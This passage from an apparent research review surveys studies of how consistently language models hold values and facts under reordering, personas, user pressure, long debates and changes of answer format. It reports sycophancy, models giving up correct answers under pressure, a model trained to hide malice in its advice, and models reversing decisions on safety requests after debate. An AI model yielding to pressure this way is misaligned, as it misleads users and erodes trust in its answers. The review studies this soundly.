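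The test is strict, because a fall from 50% to 48% at any step counts as a failure. If each of the six steps had an independent 8.3% chance of a fall, 59.5% of sequences would pass, so the result doesn't require frequent reversals. The test can also be too lenient, because a sequence that never changes passes. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had a detectable trend in only 58% of its sequences, compared with 86% for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning. Nano kept the full order only 25.3% of the time. Part of Opus's high score may therefore come from choices that hardly changed along the ladder.

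Larger models were not reliably more coherent. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%. Without reasoning, models kept the order in 68% of sequences about life and species, but in only 38% of those about personal freedom and 40% about religion. Coherence was lowest on subjects that people dispute, as it was in Moore and colleagues' survey questions.

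In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' moral choices fit a ranking. If a model judges cruelty worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than disrespect, it should judge cruelty worse than disrespect. The researchers took seven moral principles, such as physical care, fairness and loyalty, and asked models which violation was worse in each of the 21 possible pairs. They repeated this at six levels of severity and with each pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. They read the models' probabilities directly instead of sampling text, so an identical prompt should always give the same result.

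Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted a single ranking. Random choices would do so only about once in 400 sets, so the models' choices were far from random. But only eight sets fitted a ranking when every preference needed a probability of at least 90%, and six of those eight came from GPT-5.2.

A ranking may reasonably differ between levels of severity, since the violations are different, but it should not depend on which violation comes first in the prompt. Reversing the order nevertheless changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons (87%). This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier flip rates, because changing one choice among 21 can alter a ranking. Changes in as few as 4% of the choices could have produced it.

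At least one set was far worse than that. At one level of severity, 18 of Grok's 21 choices reversed, so its ranking was almost completely inverted. In those 18 pairs, it must have picked the same position both times, whichever violation was there. If the prompts always list the principles in the same order, a model that always picks the first violation will produce a perfect ranking, so a ranking is good evidence of stable values only if it stays the same when the order is reversed.

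When Wasson and colleagues averaged the choices over severity and order, four of the five models had nearly identical rankings, with violations of physical care as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad. Most people in an earlier study put the same two principles at the top and bottom. But averaging concealed how the rankings changed with severity and order. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's separate rankings.

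People's moral judgments also change with the order of the cases and the wording of the question, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether these effects are larger in models. None of the experiments described here had the same people judge a dilemma in two wordings or two orders, so they provide no human flip rate to compare with the models'.

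## Assigned personas and user identity

Assigning a model a persona, such as that of a bishop, usually means asking it for different opinions but not different facts. Experiments with personas will therefore tend to show larger changes in values than in facts, even if the model is equally consistent about both.

A model that follows an assigned role moves its answers toward that role and keeps them there when something irrelevant changes, such as the topic of an earlier conversation, while an unstable model moves its answers the wrong way or drops the role. Most of the large political shifts under personas seem to come from models following the role. Personas without a political label produce smaller shifts. The main evidence on facts concerns which facts a model selects for different users, not whether it gets them right.

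### Keeping a role across unrelated conversations

In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether models stay in an assigned role. They gave 21 models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral, Phi, Qwen and GPT-3.5 families a questionnaire based on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, such as tradition, benevolence and power. Before answering, each model had a short conversation with a second copy of itself about a topic that gave it no reason to change its answers: grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess.

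Within-person stability is the correlation between a respondent's rankings of the ten values after two different conversations. Rank-order stability is how well respondents keep their positions relative to one another on each value. To measure it, the researchers had the models play 60 characters from Tolkien's fiction and 50 real-world figures. If Gandalf values benevolence more than most other characters do after a chat about chess, he should still do so after a joke. The table compares the most stable model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, with people.

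| Measure | Mixtral | People, ages 10 to 12 | People, ages 20 to 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-person, no persona | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Rank-order, fictional characters | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Rank-order, real-world figures | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Every model had lower rank-order stability than the people did, even though the models had a much easier test. The human figures measure change over two and eight years of growing up, while the models only changed the subject of conversation. Without a persona, Mixtral did well, but the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 scored only 0.17.

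A model can have a low rank-order score even when each character's values change little. If it gives Gandalf nearly the same answers as the other characters, small changes are enough to reorder them. The results for longer conversations fit this explanation. When conversations lengthened from 3 messages to 43, Mixtral's rank-order stability on the fictional characters fell from 0.42 to about 0.16, while each character's own ranking of the values stayed as stable as before. Kovač and colleagues confirmed that the characters were drifting toward a similar set of values.

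### Political labels and moral instructions

In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave the Political Compass Test to seven open models, each playing 200,000 invented people, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach or a French filmmaker interested in cultural diplomacy. They then added the label "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to every description and repeated the test. The table shows the average change in points, on axes that run from −10 (left or libertarian) to +10 (right or authoritarian).

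| Model | Right-authoritarian: economic | Right-authoritarian: social | Left-libertarian: economic | Left-libertarian: social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | +1.42 | +2.66 | +0.68 | −1.25 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.82 | +1.83 | +1.12 | −1.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +5.20 | +6.87 | −0.90 | −1.89 |
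| Qwen2.5 72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

The right-authoritarian label shifted the three large models' economic scores as much as fully reversing their answers to four or five of the 18 economic statements would, based on Debevc and colleagues' estimate of each statement's weight. The left-libertarian label had much less effect, probably because the models already leaned that way.

Every model shifted in the direction of the right-authoritarian label, and the large models shifted furthest. Within the Qwen family, the social shift grew from 1.36 points in the smallest version to 6.88 in the largest. Reordering the answer options generally moved larger models less. The models that best withstood reordering thus moved the most under labels, and in the prompted direction, which is not what one would expect if the shifts came from instability. In a small additional test, GPT-5.1 shifted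 in similar directions.

Three small models moved to the economic right when told to be left-libertarian, contrary to the instruction. Qwen2.5 7B moved further right under this label than under the right-authoritarian one. Perhaps these models associated "libertarian" with free markets, as in American usage, and gave that word more weight than "left".

In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) told 12 models, including GPT-5.2, to endorse or reject a moral value such as care or respect for authority, then gave them the Political Compass Test. The instructions left out politics and usually presented a completed moral questionnaire as the model's own. The figures below are average differences between endorsing and rejecting each value, so they measure a wider gap than the shift from a model's ordinary position.

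| Value | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.76 | −3.67 |
| Fairness | −6.52 | −3.89 |
| Loyalty | +1.81 | +5.36 |
| Authority | +2.90 | +6.80 |
| Purity | +0.61 | +4.83 |
| Utilitarianism | +2.35 | +1.95 |
| Deontology (duty-based ethics) | −1.49 | −0.68 |

These directions mostly match what psychologists have found in people, who tend to hold left-wing views if they endorse care and fairness, and conservative views if they endorse authority and purity. But about a quarter of the models differed from the average on the social axis, moving in the authoritarian direction when they endorsed care.

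The shifts were usually larger when the model no longer had to give its own opinion. When the prompt asked for the answers most likely to appeal to a voter with a given moral outlook, the social shift for authority rose from 6.80 to 9.28 points. The models could infer the politics a moral outlook implies, but their first-person answers reflected it a little less. This result shows skill at inferring other people's values and is only weak evidence of how stable the models' own answers are.

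Model size had a less regular effect here than in Bernardelle and colleagues' experiment. Among four Qwen2.5 models, the 7-billion-parameter model reversed its answers least and the 32-billion model most, with the 72-billion model in between.

Yuan and colleagues also tested 100 people. Those who mostly endorsed utilitarian choices scored 0.8 points further right economically and 1.9 points more authoritarian socially than those who mostly rejected them. The models' social shift was almost the same size, but their economic shift was three times as large. A larger shift is unsurprising, because the people had mixed moral views while the instructions gave the models uniform ones.

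### Do a model's preferences change with its role?

A role can also change which tasks a model chooses to do. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly offered Gemma 3 27B two tasks, such as a mathematics problem and a piece of fiction, and recorded which one it completed. They used these choices to calculate a score for each task, then compared the scores across personas.

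In an initial comparison of 15 personas, only the "evil" persona's scores correlated negatively with the default assistant's. The correlation was weak (−0.15), so the evil persona's choices were nearly unrelated to the default ones rather than reversed. The prompt "You are a helpful assistant" left the scores almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.975.

Much of the change again comes from the model following instructions, because the prompts state what each character likes. The mathematician's prompt, for example, describes a love of proofs and a lack of patience for creative writing. But some personas come from training instead of a prompt. Other researchers had trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to hide malice in its advice, and its task scores also had a correlation of about −0.14 with those of the ordinary model.

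Gilg and colleagues then looked for a common mechanism behind the personas' different choices. They trained a simple statistical readout to predict the default assistant's task scores from the model's internal activity. When applied to the evil persona, the readout's predictions correlated at 0.24 with that persona's own scores, even though those scores were negatively correlated with the default assistant's. Changing the internal activity along the readout's direction also controlled the choices of every persona tested, moving the chance of choosing a given task from about 5% to about 95% on average.

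The personas seem to share part of the mechanism for ranking tasks, even though they rank the tasks differently. This is some evidence against the view that a role merely hides one fixed set of preferences, and Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of such a set. But the result may depend on the model, since the readout didn't transfer between the default Qwen 3.5 122B and a version trained to be sadistic.

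### Personas that carry no political label

Bernardelle and colleagues' first experiment, before they added any labels, is more useful for comparing values with facts. A typical persona's position was 0.76 to 1.57 points from the average of all personas, depending on the model. They also reworded the prompt and measured how far that average moved. A typical persona's distance from the average was 1.6 to 3.7 times the shift from rewording in six of the seven models, and equal to it in Mistral 7B.

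The real difference between the two effects may be smaller, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out and the average therefore understates how much rewording changes a single persona's score.

Bernardelle and colleagues also warn that some of the descriptions contain ideological cues. One, for example, is of a "socialist historian". When they grouped the personas by theme, the political group produced the most extreme positions. Business personas leaned right economically and history personas leaned left, mostly because of a few statements on topics such as corporate regulation and the sale of drinking water.

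These cues may also explain an odd result about model size. The personas covered 35% of the compass with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 49% with the 70-billion version, but their typical distance from the average fell slightly, from 1.52 to 1.45 points. With the larger model, most personas apparently stayed near the middle of the group while a few moved much further away. If those few are the openly political ones, the wider coverage comes partly from the model following the cues it was given.

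Every persona in that experiment told the model to answer as someone else, as "You are a CFO" does. A user who says "I am a CFO" is only describing themselves. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) used both forms to study environmental attitudes, with questions from a long-running German survey. They report that assigned personas shifted the answers, and that models also moved toward ideological positions that users stated, which is a form of sycophancy. A job title is a weaker cue than a stated position, but it may still lead a model to guess what the user wants to hear.

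### Which facts does each user get?

In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user's background changes the facts a model presents. They asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, adding a different user description to each of 100 requests. The descriptions included details such as age, sex, education and occupation, and came from a synthetic dataset that reflects the US population. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with a maximum of 1 for texts that the scoring model treats as identical.

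The average similarity was 0.856, ranging from 0.672 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.914 for Grok 4. As a baseline, the researchers had each model answer the same user 100 times on one topic, the health effects of genetically modified food. Twenty of the 25 models gave less similar answers across users than to that one user. When the researchers instead compared the people, organizations and other names mentioned in the answers, only 14 of the 25 models were less consistent across users, about as many as expected by chance.

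Even the result for similarity of meaning is uncertain. Answers about genetically modified food had a similarity of 0.872 across users, higher than the average for all 15 topics. Banyas and colleagues don't make clear whether they compared the repeated answers only with answers on the same topic. If they used the average for all topics instead, the choice of topic could account for part of the difference.

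Banyas and colleagues conclude that consistency has no robust correlation with how controversial a topic is, though they suggest earlier that it fell on politically contested topics. Answers about the US trade deficit were the most similar (0.925), but those about crime rates among illegal immigrants came second (0.877). Answers about housing costs were the least similar (0.821), below those about abortion access (0.839) and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict (0.841). They suggest that the availability of a standard set of statistics matters more than controversy. Only one topic had repeated answers for a single user, so the low score for housing costs may have little to do with who is asking.

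These answers can also differ without contradicting each other, so the differences aren't the same as the inconsistency in earlier sections. When asked whether the US–Mexico border is secure, Qwen3-Max began some answers with the work of the border agency and others with the length of the border, and both openings can be true. Users who got the first opening were 39 years old on average, and those who got the second were 21. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave minors simpler answers, with comparisons such as showing a library card, which lowers the similarity score but may be good teaching. Banyas and colleagues didn't check accuracy, so their results can't show that a model tells one user that Australia's capital is Canberra and another that it is Sydney.

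### How far does a neutral persona move values and facts?

The best figure for values comes from Bernardelle and colleagues' experiment, where the typical distance was 0.76 to 1.57 points on 20-point axes. That is more than rewording moved the average in most of the models, but some of the descriptions were political and all of them assigned a role. For facts, a user's background made the wording and emphasis of answers somewhat less similar in most models but had no clear effect on which names the answers mentioned.

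These results can't show whether political or factual answers change more, because one experiment varied the model's assigned persona and the other varied the user's identity. The political test also made the model choose among fixed options, while the factual requests let it choose from many true statements, so its factual answers could change completely without contradicting each other.

A factual test with an answer key would be a better match. Bernardelle and colleagues cite earlier work in which personas reduced factual accuracy. Yang and colleagues' medical questions come closer to a neutral change of identity, although the identity was the patient's. Changing the patient's gender led DeepSeek-R1 to change its answers less than one percentage point more often than paraphrasing the question did. The political experiments report only average positions, not how often individual answers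 changed.

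## Long conversations and user pressure

A user can pressure a model about a value or a fact, for example by claiming to be certain that euthanasia is wrong or that Australia's capital is Sydney. In the one experiment that applied the same pressure to both kinds of question, models changed their answers slightly more often on questions of opinion than on questions of fact. But the form of the pressure and how well the model had learned the fact mattered much more than whether the question was about opinion or fact.

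Most tests can't be used to compare values with facts, because they score the two differently. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), for example, uses one benchmark that counts how often a model gives up a correct answer after pushback, and another that counts how often it agrees with a user's opinion. The second benchmark makes a model look sycophantic even if it would have held that opinion anyway.

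### The same pressure on facts and opinions

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) uses questions from mathematics, physics, political science and a general opinion category. One question is whether governments should introduce a universal basic income. Each prompt includes one of two short passages of evidence, which support opposite answers. The user then asserts one of the answers, speaking as a student, an economist with years of experience, or a Nobel laureate who is absolutely certain and adds, "Surely you agree?"

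A separate model estimates the probability $d(a,b)$ that two responses contradict each other. The pressure score compares the response under low pressure with the response under high pressure, and averages the result over the two passages $C$ and $C'$:

$$\mathrm{PSS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[d(r_{\text{low}}(C),\, r_{\text{high}}(C)) + d(r_{\text{low}}(C'),\, r_{\text{high}}(C'))\big]$$

The stance-consistency rate is the percentage of responses under pressure that keep the position the model took without pressure on the same question and passage. A response counts as keeping the position if the probability of a contradiction is below 0.35. The table shows the results before any training against sycophancy.

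| Model | Pressure score, facts | Pressure score, opinions | Stance consistency, facts | Stance consistency, opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | 0.019 | 0.053 | 98.1% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.014 | 0.040 | 98.6% | 96.0% |
| Gemma-2 | 0.037 | 0.063 | 96.3% | 93.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.049 | 0.081 | 95.1% | 91.9% |
| Qwen3 | 0.016 | 0.035 | 98.4% | 96.5% |
| Llama-3 | 0.112 | 0.065 | 88.8% | 93.5% |
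| Llama-3.1 | 0.030 | 0.068 | 97.1% | 93.2% |
| Mean | 0.040 | 0.058 | 96.1% | 94.2% |

On both measures, six of the seven models were less consistent about opinions than about facts, and Llama-3 was less consistent about facts. On average, 5.8% of opinion answers changed under pressure, compared with 3.9% of factual answers. This relative difference of nearly 50% is similar to the one Kamal and colleagues found for changes to the prompt.

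The pressure score is the weaker of the two measures because it compares two pressured answers with each other. A model that has already given in to the student can't give in further to the laureate, so its score stays low. Mohsin and colleagues scored a set of artificial responses that always sided with the user and got only 0.075, which is lower than Llama-3's score on facts.

The gap in stance consistency is also uncertain. The test used 119 groups of questions, or about 60 of each kind if evenly divided, so a difference of two or three points in a single model could be chance. Finding the gap in six models is stronger evidence, but they all answered the same questions, and a few questions that every model answers inconsistently could produce the same gap in all six.

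Some of the changes can't be due to pressure. A breakdown for Llama-3.1 separates prompts where the passage supported the user from those where it contradicted the user.

| Passage | Factual answers changed | Opinion answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the user | 2.1% | 5.9% |
| Contradicts the user | 4.9% | 10.3% |

When the passage supports the user, the model should already agree with the user before any pressure, so there is nothing to give way on. Opinions still changed 3.8 points more often than facts. The difference rose to 5.4 points when the passage contradicted the user, so most of it was present without any conflict. It may come from ordinary variation between answers, or from mistakes by the model that detects contradictions. A retest baseline would have helped to settle this. (The breakdown also implies a slightly lower overall consistency on opinions than the main table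 gives.)

The choice of questions also matters, because all the factual ones come from mathematics and physics, and none from subjects such as history or biography. The line between fact and opinion isn't always clear either. In a related test, Mohsin and colleagues classify whether austerity reliably reduces government debt in the long run as a matter of opinion, although it is a contested empirical question. Every question comes with passages supporting two opposing answers, so one passage for each factual question must support a wrong answer. A model that keeps a wrong answer it got from a passage can still score as consistent.

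### What training did to the gap

Mohsin and colleagues then trained the models with rewards for keeping to the answers they gave without pressure and for following the evidence. Average stance consistency rose to 97.2% on facts and 96.6% on opinions, so the gap shrank from 1.9 points to 0.6.

One of the entries behind these averages looks wrong. The trained Llama-3.1 has identical results for facts and opinions on all five of the study's measures, but a more detailed breakdown implies a stance consistency of 97.9% on facts and 96.5% on opinions. Without that model, the gap still falls by about half, from 1.5 points to 0.7.

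A bigger concern is that the training rewarded almost exactly what the test measures and used the same contradiction detector as the test. Mohsin and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1 on 200 prompts that put the pressure inside a story, such as a professor's claim or a view that everyone in a department shares. Training raised the share of prompts on which the model kept its position from 95.4% to 97.4% for facts and from 92.1% to 94.2% for opinions, so the gap barely changed. Training can evidently make a model steadier on both kinds of question, but there is little sign that it makes opinions as steady as facts when the pressure takes an unfamiliar form.

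### Firm opinions and soft facts

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports a test that covers tastes, social issues and facts. The user takes one side of a topic in some trials and the opposite side in others, and a consistent model should not agree with both.

| Topic | Agreement with one side | Agreement with the other |
|---|---|---|
| Cats or dogs | 100% | 95% |
| Summer or winter | 100% | 75% |
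| Vegetarianism | 85% | 0% |
| Remote work | 100% | 10% |
| Sugar (classed as a "soft" fact) | 90% | 74% |
| Evolution | 0% | 100% |
| Shape of the Earth | 0% | 100% |

Answers shifted toward the user's view on cats and dogs and stayed firm on evolution, as one would expect if models were less consistent about values than about facts. But they also stayed firm on vegetarianism, a question of values, and shifted on sugar, a question of fact. A model that leans strongly one way at the start seems less likely to change its answer, whether or not the question has a correct one. The test used only 20 trials per statement and covered few topics, so it can't show how common firm opinions are, and its "casual friend" prompt may have encouraged agreement.

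### How easily pressure moves a fact

Even on factual questions, the form of the pressure matters a great deal. Mohsin and colleagues ran five models, four of them from their main experiment, on an older benchmark of factual sycophancy. Sycophancy rates were 69% to 80% when the prompt suggested a wrong answer, but 0% to 6% when the user only asked "Are you sure?" after an answer. Factual answers may have changed so seldom in the main experiment because the models could take them from the evidence passages provided.

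Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested answers from memory on a much larger scale. They gave 14 open models 42,608 short factual questions, first alone and then with a right or wrong answer that the user endorsed in one of 21 ways. Averaged over nine topics, the models changed 19.5% of their correct answers to wrong ones after a wrong suggestion, and 4.5% after a right one. The 4.5% is a rough baseline for the effect of adding any such text, so the content of the wrong suggestion probably accounts for about 15 of the 19.5 percentage points.

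The rate at which models abandoned correct answers depended heavily on difficulty, which Seo and colleagues defined by how many of three reference models could answer the question. In geography, models abandoned 10.7% of their correct answers to the easiest questions and 43.2% to the hardest. The rate also varied by topic, with 15.5% for science and technology and 23.6% for questions about people. That difference is several times larger than the gap between facts and opinions in Mohsin and colleagues' experiment, so the gap might have disappeared or reversed if their factual questions had been about people's lives.

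The wording that reduced accuracy most was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" Accuracy fell by 29 points, to 28%. Attributing the answer to an expert had the next largest effect, a drop of 16 points. But the first wording arguably changes the question, because the user has just said what "we" think, so X is a sensible reply. Seo and colleagues acknowledge this.

Some of the other errors may not be errors either. Models switched from a correct answer to a supposedly wrong one 84% of the time when asked what sort of creature a water moccasin is. Seo and colleagues explain that for such questions, the wrong suggestion is sometimes a broader or narrower category than the correct answer, such as "reptile" or "viper" instead of "snake".

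Accuracy differed by at most two points depending on whether the user claimed to be an expert in the subject, an expert in something else or no expert at all. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Mohsin and colleagues, where the laureate moved Llama-3.1 more than the student did. Its stance consistency fell from 98.1% to 95.3% on facts and from 94.4% to 88.7% on opinions. But the laureate also expressed far more certainty, and Seo and colleagues found that a user's confidence does matter. They also suggest that authority has more influence on questions that are open to dispute, which would fit the larger fall for opinions.

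*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-Plus and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite on 12,165 yes/no questions taken from Chinese search queries, with and without a user's stated belief. The models could answer yes, no or "uncertain". When the user's stated belief was wrong, DeepSeek without reasoning changed 12.1% of its correct answers to incorrect ones and 18.4% to "uncertain".

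DeepSeek seems to give way less easily than these figures suggest. Its overall accuracy fell by 4.1 points when the user stated a wrong belief and by 3.4 points when the user stated a right one. Adding a sentence to the prompt apparently disturbed many answers whatever the sentence said, and this seems to account for most of the change. Qwen with reasoning followed the user more clearly, since its accuracy fell by 5.2 points when the user was wrong and rose by 9.7 points when the user was right.

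Answers that were uncertain at the start changed most. With reasoning on, Qwen changed 56.1% of its "uncertain" answers to the user's wrong answer. Reasoning made all three models less likely to change a correct answer to "uncertain", but more likely to change an "uncertain" answer to the user's wrong one.

Instructing models to resist the user's view raised the accuracy of Qwen with reasoning by 7.2 points but lowered that of Doubao without reasoning from 42.1% to 37.8%. Doubao also gave uncertain answers to half of all questions, up from 36%. A benchmark that counts only agreement with false beliefs would score Doubao's change as an improvement.

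### When the pressure lasts longer

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a long task and then asked the question again. In one task, two models debated opposite sides for ten rounds. The topics were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns. In another, a model read up to 80,000 words from political and historical publications before answering 51 political survey questions again.

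Geng and colleagues measured stated beliefs by asking the model to choose between a supporting and an opposing statement. They also measured behaviour by giving the model a task in which each available action implied a position. For example, choosing a vegan restaurant would count as support for veganism. The table gives the percentage of answers and actions that changed.

| Model | Stated belief, debate | Behaviour, debate | Stated belief, reading | Behaviour, reading |
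|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 25.6% |

The debate figures are far higher than those for a single assertion by a user, but debates contain arguments, and some of these may justify a change of mind. Half of the debates were about whether to help with a safety request, and Geng and colleagues chose requests that one model had accepted and another had refused. A model that changes its mind about such a request has not necessarily changed its position on a moral question.

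The reading figures probably include some ordinary instability. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its answers, but they moved towards the politics of the text by a net of only 7.2 points for conservative texts and 1.4 points for progressive ones. Since half the texts were of each kind, about a third of the changes must have been away from the politics of the text.

When another model tried to persuade them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 made most of their changes in stated belief in the early rounds, but the changes in their behaviour kept growing up to the tenth round. Checking only what a model says would therefore miss part of the effect of a long conversation.

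Models also change their factual answers under pressure over several rounds. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three models on questions that each could answer correctly even with the options swapped. All three changed more answers after several rounds of a wrong opinion than after a single round. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a user kept defending wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, and the ordinary model ended with 59.6% accuracy. Assigning it an "objective" persona raised this to 81.9%. As with stated beliefs, most first changes to an answer came in the early turns.

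Nobody seems to have tested models on factual questions using the same debates or reading tasks, so GPT-5's 54.7% can't be compared with a figure for facts. *SPINE* (2026) points out that earlier tests of repeated pressure were short or followed a fixed script, so they are also a poor guide to long conversations.

### Giving way to pressure and accepting an argument

Sycophancy tests often fail to distinguish between giving in to pressure and accepting a good argument. *FIGS* (2026) criticizes an earlier benchmark for counting every changed answer as sycophancy, even when the change was justified.

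A user's word can be weak evidence about a fact, which makes the distinction less clear. Suppose a model considers its own answer twice as likely as the user's, and users are three times as likely to name an answer when it is true as when it is false. The user's answer is now 1.5 times as likely as the model's, so the model should switch. If the model had started out considering its own answer 30 times as likely, it should not switch. Seo and colleagues found roughly this pattern, with models keeping their answers on easy facts and abandoning them on hard ones. Models also corrected 52.8% of their wrong answers when the user suggested the right one. It's much less clear that a user's certainty about euthanasia is evidence of anything, so the same amount of yielding may be harder to defend on a moral question.

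Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, studied the effect of arguments without user pressure. They took 107 controversial issues, and human-written arguments on both sides, from a website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica. They asked nine models neutrally worded questions about these issues, but tested four of the models on only ten issues. The questions came with no arguments, arguments for one side only, three times as many arguments for one side as for the other, or an equal number for each side.

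Before seeing any arguments, the models gave the same answer at least 95% of the time in 38.6% of model-issue pairs. Arguments shifted many of the less settled answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku was initially evenly split on whether to remove historical statues, but it favoured removal every time after seeing arguments for it and opposed removal 97% of the time after seeing arguments against it.

Triedman and Shmatikov summarize such changes in an open-mindedness score from 0 to 100, and decline to say whether a high score is good. The five models tested on every issue scored between 5.2 and 7.1. These scores look low partly because even a model that always sided with the majority of the arguments would score only about 33. Arguments for a position the model already holds can't change that position. The formula is also unclear, because as defined, a complete reversal from 100% in favour to 100% against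 adds nothing to the score, but the worked example counts a reversal as a large change.

Some of the models' changes in position don't look like careful weighing of arguments. Llama 3.1 405B opposed the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, every time it was given only arguments against the law, but only 6.7% of the time when a single supporting argument appeared among the opposing ones.

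Geng and colleagues tested whether political texts persuade models through their specific statements about an issue. They masked between 10 and 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic and repeated the reading experiment on a small selection of texts and topics. Grok 4 still changed 83% to 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts, compared with about 90% without masking. They conclude that a text's general framing matters more than the specific information in it. But the masking may have left relevant arguments in place, since 200 sentences are a small part of a long book and an argument for limited government can bear on gun control without mentioning guns.

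Mohsin and colleagues paired every question with two opposing passages, so they could in principle have compared how far evidence moves a model's answers about facts and about opinions. Their measure of how much a model's answers differ between the passages is higher for facts in all seven models. But they define the measure in two incompatible ways and report a negative value, which the main definition rules out, so the comparison can't be trusted.

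The clearest separation of pressure from evidence comes from Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*. To 500 contested yes/no questions, they added a sentence that expressed only a degree of certainty, such as "It is certainly the case" or its negation. Their score compares how often a model says yes after each:

$$S = \log_{10}\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{user suggests yes})}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{user suggests no})}$$

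A score of zero means the user's view makes no difference. Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 4B averaged about 0.65, which means they were about four and a half times as likely to answer yes when the user suggested that answer.

Bhalla and Gligorić then showed the models worked examples of a method for resisting pressure, which included considering what the answer would be if the user had assumed the opposite. This brought the score close to zero for most of the six models, although Claude Haiku 4.5 overcorrected and leaned against whatever the user suggested. Telling models not to be sycophantic was less reliable and made Llama worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model they also tested with explicit evidence. After learning to ignore the user's certainty, it still changed its answers in response to evidence.

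## Questionnaire answers, free-form answers and choices

A model could answer, in every wording and under any pressure, that honesty matters more than kindness, and then advise a user to tell a white lie. Most of the tests described so far would not detect this because they keep the answer format fixed. Studies that change the format find that the values a model states in a questionnaire only loosely match those it expresses in longer answers or choices. Some of the mismatch comes from the scoring, and some from making a model choose when it has no clear preference. Factual answers aren't clearly more consistent across formats. In a benchmark that included textbook economics, the economics answers matched less often than the answers about values, probably because applying a theory is harder than defining it.

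### Short choices and long arguments

Röttger and colleagues found that models' answers to political questions changed between multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and Moore and colleagues tested the same change of format on their value questions. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) instead compared the priorities behind the answers, using base and trained versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

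In the short format, a model chose between two actions in each of the 1,360 dilemmas in DailyDilemmas. In one dilemma, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status, which sets honesty and courage against privacy and independence. Each choice counts as a win for the team of values behind the chosen action over the team behind the other. An algorithm designed for rating players in team games uses these wins to score each of 301 values.

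In the long format, the model wrote exactly 5, 10 or 20 arguments about the same dilemma, starting with those that reflected the values it found most appropriate. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument. A value $v$ gets a higher score the earlier it appears:

$$w(v) = -\frac{1}{|R_v|}\sum_{r \in R_v}\frac{\text{pos}_r(v)}{k}$$

Here $R_v$ is the set of responses that express the value, $\text{pos}_r(v)$ is the position of the first argument that does so, and $k$ is the number of arguments.

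Scores from short answers correlated only weakly with scores from long answers, whether the long answers contained 5, 10 or 20 arguments. Training improved the match modestly. Long answers of different lengths didn't match one another well either, and the 5-argument scores differed more from the 10- and 20-argument scores than those two did from each other. Agreement between lengths was generally lower on 63 survey questions about subjects such as crime and automation than on the everyday dilemmas, and training didn't reliably improve agreement on the survey questions. Short and long answers can be compared only on the dilemmas, because the survey questions have no values attached to their options.

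A weak correlation is partly what one would expect from these two scores. The long score ignores how often a value comes up, so a value that appears first in a single response outranks one that appears second in hundreds. Noise also puts a ceiling on the correlation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{short}}\,R_{\text{long}}}$$

where each $R$ is the correlation a score would have with a fresh measurement of itself. If both were 0.5, even perfectly matching priorities would produce a correlation of only 0.5. Nair and Wang checked part of this by sampling ten long answers to each dilemma. OLMo, one of the models with a poor match between formats, also agreed poorly with itself across those samples, so its low correlation is weak evidence that the format changed its priorities.

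### Questionnaires and ordinary replies

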